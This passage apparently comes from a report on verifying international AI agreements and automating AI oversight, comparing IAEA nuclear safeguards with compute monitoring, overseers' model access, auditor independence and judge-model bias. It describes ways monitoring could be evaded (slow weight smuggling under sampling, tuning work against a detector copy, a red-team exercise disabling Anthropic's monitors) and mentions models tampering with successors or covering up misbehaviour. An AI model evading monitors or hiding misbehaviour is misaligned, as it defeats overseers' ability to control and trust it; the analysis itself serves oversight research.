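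Legal authority explains less than one might expect. The workshop summary cites no rule that forbids an AI to recommend a conclusion, and notes that safeguards agreements require the agency to "take full account of technological developments". Officials who are free to reject a recommendation keep their authority. The law does settle who is responsible for the result. The programme of the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026) states that the agency "holds the mandate and operational responsibility for safeguards", and the agency's governing board can report a country to the UN Security Council.

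States' trust seems more important. A country can already refuse a particular inspector, and it might object to a particular model too. The 2021 prototype came partly from American government laboratories, and a government hostile to the United States could cite that to dismiss an accusation. It could also demand to examine the model, then use what it learned to evade detection later. Even the cameras depend on cooperation. In June 2025 Iran announced that it had stopped cooperating with the IAEA, and it removed cameras from its centrifuge halls, according to Erickson, of the Georgia Institute of Technology.

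So the ban on recommendations seems to reflect both technical caution, which may fade, and a political need for a person who can defend the finding. Economic pressure will push the agency to delegate more. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a rising workload and strained budgets, lists AI tools among its 17 top priorities for outside support, and announces an initiative to find more uses for AI. The time inspectors save on reviewing video will probably go to other inspection work, at least while new reactors keep adding to their workload.

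### What would correspond to a cask

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements also start with something physical. An ideal agreement might forbid dangerous AI, but experts can't yet specify safety well enough to check it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore substitutes limits on training compute, which depends on chips that inspectors can count.

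The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requires inspectors to establish four things:

1. The declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed.
2. Those models have the required properties, such as acceptable results in a safety test.
3. Known data centres did no undeclared work.
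4. Nobody has a hidden data centre large enough to break the agreement.

Nuclear surveillance review mainly resembles the third of these checks. The table shows what the parts of a nuclear inspection would correspond to.

| Nuclear plant | Data centre | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cask of spent fuel | AI chip | A chip can switch to forbidden work without moving |
| Declaration of material and movements | Log of the models, data and code that ran | The log contains valuable secrets |
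| Camera | Network tap or power sensor | The signal may not reveal the purpose of the work |
| Undeclared cask movement | Traffic or power use that the log doesn't explain | Faults and inefficient code can look similar |
| Measurement of a suspicious cask | Rerun of recorded work on a trusted computer | Two honest runs may differ slightly |

The first row matters most. Moving a cask takes a crane and a lot of time, and the fuel is dangerous wherever it goes. But the same chip can answer medical questions in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon, and it would look the same in a photograph both times.

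The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives this example and argues that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. The paper is right about harm but too pessimistic about computation. As described earlier, a chip's power use can distinguish training from other work, though it can't identify what a model is learning. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about tamper-detecting power meters, which can measure a chip's energy use but can't verify the computation inside it.

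### Checking records without reading them

A network tap could supply some of the missing detail. But no government would let a rival read all the traffic of its best AI laboratory. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record the traffic without revealing it:

1. The device sits on every data cable between the computing cluster and the outside world.
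2. It rewrites the parts of each message that could hide a code, such as arbitrary numbers in the header, and changes the exact timing.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends the inspectors only the hash. The operator keeps the full data and can watch the outgoing signal to make sure that nothing else leaks.
4. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes. The operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors.

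If the operator changed the data afterwards, the hashes wouldn't match. The tap is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the cluster unnoticed, but it can't stop the work itself. It also depends on physical monitoring to rule out other cables and radio links.

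Unlike a camera, this system relies on sampling. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. A developer who cheated slowly could be much harder to catch. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. A busy 100-gigabit link carries about a million gigabytes a day, so a developer who smuggled the model out over 30 days would falsify only 0.0025% of the traffic. With records of equal size, 3,200 checks would have an 8% chance of detecting this, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 120,000 checks.

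Numbers like that rule out checking by hand. Computers could do the checking if they could reliably rerun the recorded work, but that is a difficult problem that the device does not solve. So verifying AI agreements would have to be more automated than nuclear inspection from the start.

The need to protect secrets is another reason to automate the verification of AI agreements. An inspector who watches casks learns little that a rival could use, but one who reads training code may learn how to build the model. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests having an AI screen all the code at high-risk laboratories and report only what is relevant to compliance, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. The two sides could then delete the AI's records, whereas they could not erase a human inspector's memory. States may therefore prefer a machine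 judge for AI agreements, even though they seem to prefer a human one in nuclear inspection.

Both sides would still have to agree on the AI that does the review. Scher points out that inspectors would have difficulty confirming that the AI reviewed all the code it should have, that nobody tricked it, and that it didn't sabotage the verification itself. The UN board describes a partial solution called confidential computing, in which both sides approve a program that runs on data neither will show the other. It warns that some governments could probably defeat this protection. Scher's 28 possible mechanisms also include full-time human auditors, modelled on the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

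### Cheats who adapt and sites nobody declared

AI researchers have at least tested their detectors against deliberate deception, whereas the nuclear tests of 2021 used ordinary surveillance images. Of the 93 training programs in Rahman and Tajdari's data, 59 were disguised as other work. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 disguised samples and 930 ordinary ones, though they describe these attacks as only a first look.

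But a data-centre operator can also adapt much faster than a nuclear operator. Disguising a cask requires altering a heavy object in a plant where many people could see it happen, while an operator trying to disguise a training run can test thousands of variations overnight on a private copy of the detector. Keeping the detector secret would make this harder, but the operator would then have to accept a device whose behaviour it couldn't check. Baker and colleagues expect monitoring devices on or around chips to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

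They therefore combine technical checks with three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology. AI could compare 500 interview transcripts and find contradictions, but an engineer who risks prison to report a secret project will want a credible promise of protection, and perhaps asylum.

People matter even more when a site is undeclared, because no camera is there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the IAEA as a model for AI and cites its discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iran and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Neither case shows the value of reviewing footage. An Iranian opposition group drew attention to the secret sites in 2002, and in North Korea the agency's analysis of samples contradicted the official account. Inspectors could not sample for computation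 in the way they collect particles from nuclear work with a cloth, because computation leaves only heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known sites. The researchers consider this manageable, because inspectors who remain unsure can have the power switched off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because very few factories make them. Finding existing hidden chips is the first verification task to fail as the permitted amount of computing falls. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The public catalogue they cite locates only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it targeted large sites and a government could find more.

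A ban on certain research would be even harder to verify. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique could detect every cluster that small. Large experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them to learn whether an idea works at scale. An agreement could therefore slow forbidden research, but verifiers could not confirm that it had stopped.

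### How long the nuclear tools took

About five years passed between the proof of concept for casks and the JRC's announcement that inspectors were introducing its tool across the EU. The two are different systems, so this interval measures the field's progress rather than one product's. The wait is longer if counted from the release of the underlying technology, YOLOv3, which had been freely available since 2018.

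According to the JRC, initial training of the models is quick and uses limited data, but lengthy testing and validation with the inspectors follow. AI can shorten the programming, and newer models may not need separate training for each camera. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried general models that let users search surveillance images with a written description. During a training exercise, the software processed the images overnight and the developers showed participants the results on the final day. But inspectors would still have to find out how often such a search misses something at each plant.

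An AI agreement might get more funding than the IAEA, which depends on voluntary contributions to develop new tools, and might be treated as more urgent. Some of the work could also begin immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible with current technology, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

The nuclear tools had one large advantage, however, because cameras were already in place, operators had to declare their material, and inspectors had a right to enter. AI reduced the time needed to review the pictures. Negotiators of an AI agreement would first have to win the right to install the equivalent of a camera, and engineers would have to build one that both sides trusted.

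## Whether overseers can obtain and rely on the strongest models

To automate a task with an AI model, a regulator's staff need access to the model, enough computing power to run it, and permission to give it confidential data. AI developers have all of this first, so they could automate their own research months before their overseers automate oversight.

The gap between the models developers have and those overseers can obtain may be growing. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause may reduce misuse, but it also keeps agencies with ordinary customer accounts from using the next models Anthropic trains.

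TasteVal gives a rough idea of the effect of such a delay. Leading models' efficiency in choosing experiments has doubled about every three months, so an overseer whose model was six months behind the developer's would need about four times as much computing power to reach the same result. The quality of the models' final results has risen much more slowly, by about a third in six months. On tasks like these, a well-funded agency could make up for a slightly older model by spending more on computing power.

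### Access before release

Some overseers already have access to models that the public can't use. For a risk report published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In October, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

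OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Under a US executive order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily share their most powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before a planned release, CGTN (2026) reports. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14. Because the 30 days depend on a planned release, the government might never receive a model that a company uses only internally under this arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal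 use, for example if a misaligned model tampers with its successor.

An overseer that is allowed to test a model may not be allowed to use it for other work. An agency could run 1,000 hacking tasks on a new model and still have to analyse the results with an older one. METR has more freedom because AI companies give it tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. METR's preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 took ten working days, so evaluators who got a new model on the first day could finish a similar assessment before the wait ended, but not a study like METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research.

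### Budgets and security rules

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's stock market debut in November brought in $81 billion, more than 1,000 times as much, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

A small budget is enough for many tests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, that would pay for about 3,500 attempts at AISI's hardest cyber range. A small budget matters more when the overseer has an opponent. If a developer sets thousands of agents to look for loopholes in a compute threshold, a regulator with 50 agents will probably find fewer loopholes than the developer does.

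Security concerns can limit an overseer's access to the strongest models even when it has enough money. METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026). Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a company might still hesitate to give its best model to a small organisation that attracts such attacks.

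*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in audits. Auditors who see technical details can give better assurance, but their access creates more opportunities for leaks. A company can reduce that risk by using its own staff as auditors, but they may be less independent.

Agencies also have secrets to protect. The IAEA's security rules and limited computing power already restrict which AI its inspectors can use. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, inspectors can't use it to review footage that has to stay inside the agency.

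### Using a company's model to audit the company

Suppose an auditor uses Claude to check Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could stop providing free tokens after a harsh report. If Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, the company might also be able to see what the auditor is looking for. Claude may also rate another Claude model too favorably and share its blind spots.

METR has rules against some of these conflicts. It takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and says it will disclose any conflict it can't remove. But it uses "significant free tokens". Such gifts can be valuable. *Financial Transparency*, published by the research organisation MATS, values the ChatGPT and Codex access that OpenAI gave MATS in March 2026 at $120,000.

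Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor who couldn't finish the work without Claude would arguably fail that test. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a similar doubt about independence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which could give Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

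### Whether judge models favour their relatives

Judge models often favour their own answers, but this bias is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's score with a reference score that stands in for the answer's true quality. If a model gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and the reference score is 7, the bias is one point, whatever the other answers scored.

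*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judge models ranked their own medical answers with how other judges ranked them. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, so auditors can't rely on anonymous transcripts to remove it.

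The bias varies a lot between models. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some judges underrated themselves. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Many of these effects were small, though they could still change the ranking of models with similar scores.

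For judges that handle images as well as text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models. This is fairly weak evidence, because nine or more pairings would show favouritism about 7% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

Many of the judge models in these studies are now old, and they were grading answers rather than looking for dangerous behaviour. Still, an auditor can easily avoid most of this favouritism by choosing a judge from a different company. This may not remove all of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that function like them, which could include models from other companies.

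Mixing suppliers also helps less with blind spots that their models share. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of dangerous transcripts, and half of each judge's misses have a common cause, such as a false explanation that both accept. About 11% of dangerous transcripts would then get past both judges, compared with 4% if their mistakes were independent.

Human spot checks can reveal a blind spot if it is common. If the judges have wrongly cleared 5% of transcripts, a person who reads 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the errors. At 0.1%, the person would need to read thousands for the same chance, as with the falsified network records. For rare dangers, the person's time may be better spent writing realistic examples of misbehaviour, hiding them among the ordinary transcripts and counting how many the judges catch.

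### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 has created sudden demand for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

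Qualified people are scarce. If each of the six companies wanted a team as large as the one METR has at Anthropic, together they would need 36 evaluators. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leaders. Larger firms such as Accenture can supply more people, but letting AI do much of the work is an obvious temptation.

An audit done mostly by AI could probably satisfy the accord. As Mascellino describes it, the requirement covers who does the audit and what they assess, but not how they do it. An independent firm could therefore send in a few people with many AI agents. Anthropic couldn't meet the requirement by having Claude inspect the company's controls, because no outsider would be involved. But the accord is voluntary, so no regulator is responsible for rejecting a poor audit.

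The usefulness of an automated audit would depend on what it checks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If a company claims that it monitors every agent it uses internally, AI could check a list of those agents against the monitoring logs overnight. Someone would still have to find out whether the list was complete, perhaps by talking to employees.

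Testing whether a control can withstand an attack is harder. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. Real models would have found this much harder, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately. AI agents could repeat attacks like these every time the company changed its monitors. At the time, METR found agents significantly weaker at tasks that require stealth or anticipating an opponent, but agents have since become much better at hacking.

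Tests of the model itself most need to be repeated often. Gomez and colleagues expect the results to go out of date quickly as new models and jailbreaks appear, while the rules on who can stop a release change much less often. An auditor could check those rules once a year without much help from AI.

### When a public model is good enough

Overseers may not need the strongest model for most of their work. Screening export records, comparing a draft standard with the law and adding up training compute don't get harder when a developer trains a better model. Once a publicly available model can do these tasks well, any agency that can afford it and is allowed to give it the data can automate them.

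A rival's public model may also be nearly as good as the one a company is holding back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". An auditor could therefore examine Anthropic with an OpenAI model, which would also avoid much of the conflict of interest. This would be less practical if every leading company held back its best models.

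Developers themselves need good evaluations to improve their models and sell them with confidence. Some of the resulting tools will reach overseers, as Anthropic's Petri already has. Evaluators share tools too. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. But developers have less reason to build tests whose main effect would be to delay their next product.

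Public models are least likely to be enough when the overseer has to outwit a stronger model. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and an older model used as a reviewer may not notice. Overseers who need the newest models for this work currently depend on companies' goodwill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that covers testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, with mandatory tests carried out by government agencies or organisations they license. Such a law could give overseers a right to access. To help with automation, it would also have to let them use the models for their own analysis and give them a computing budget that the companies couldn't withdraw.
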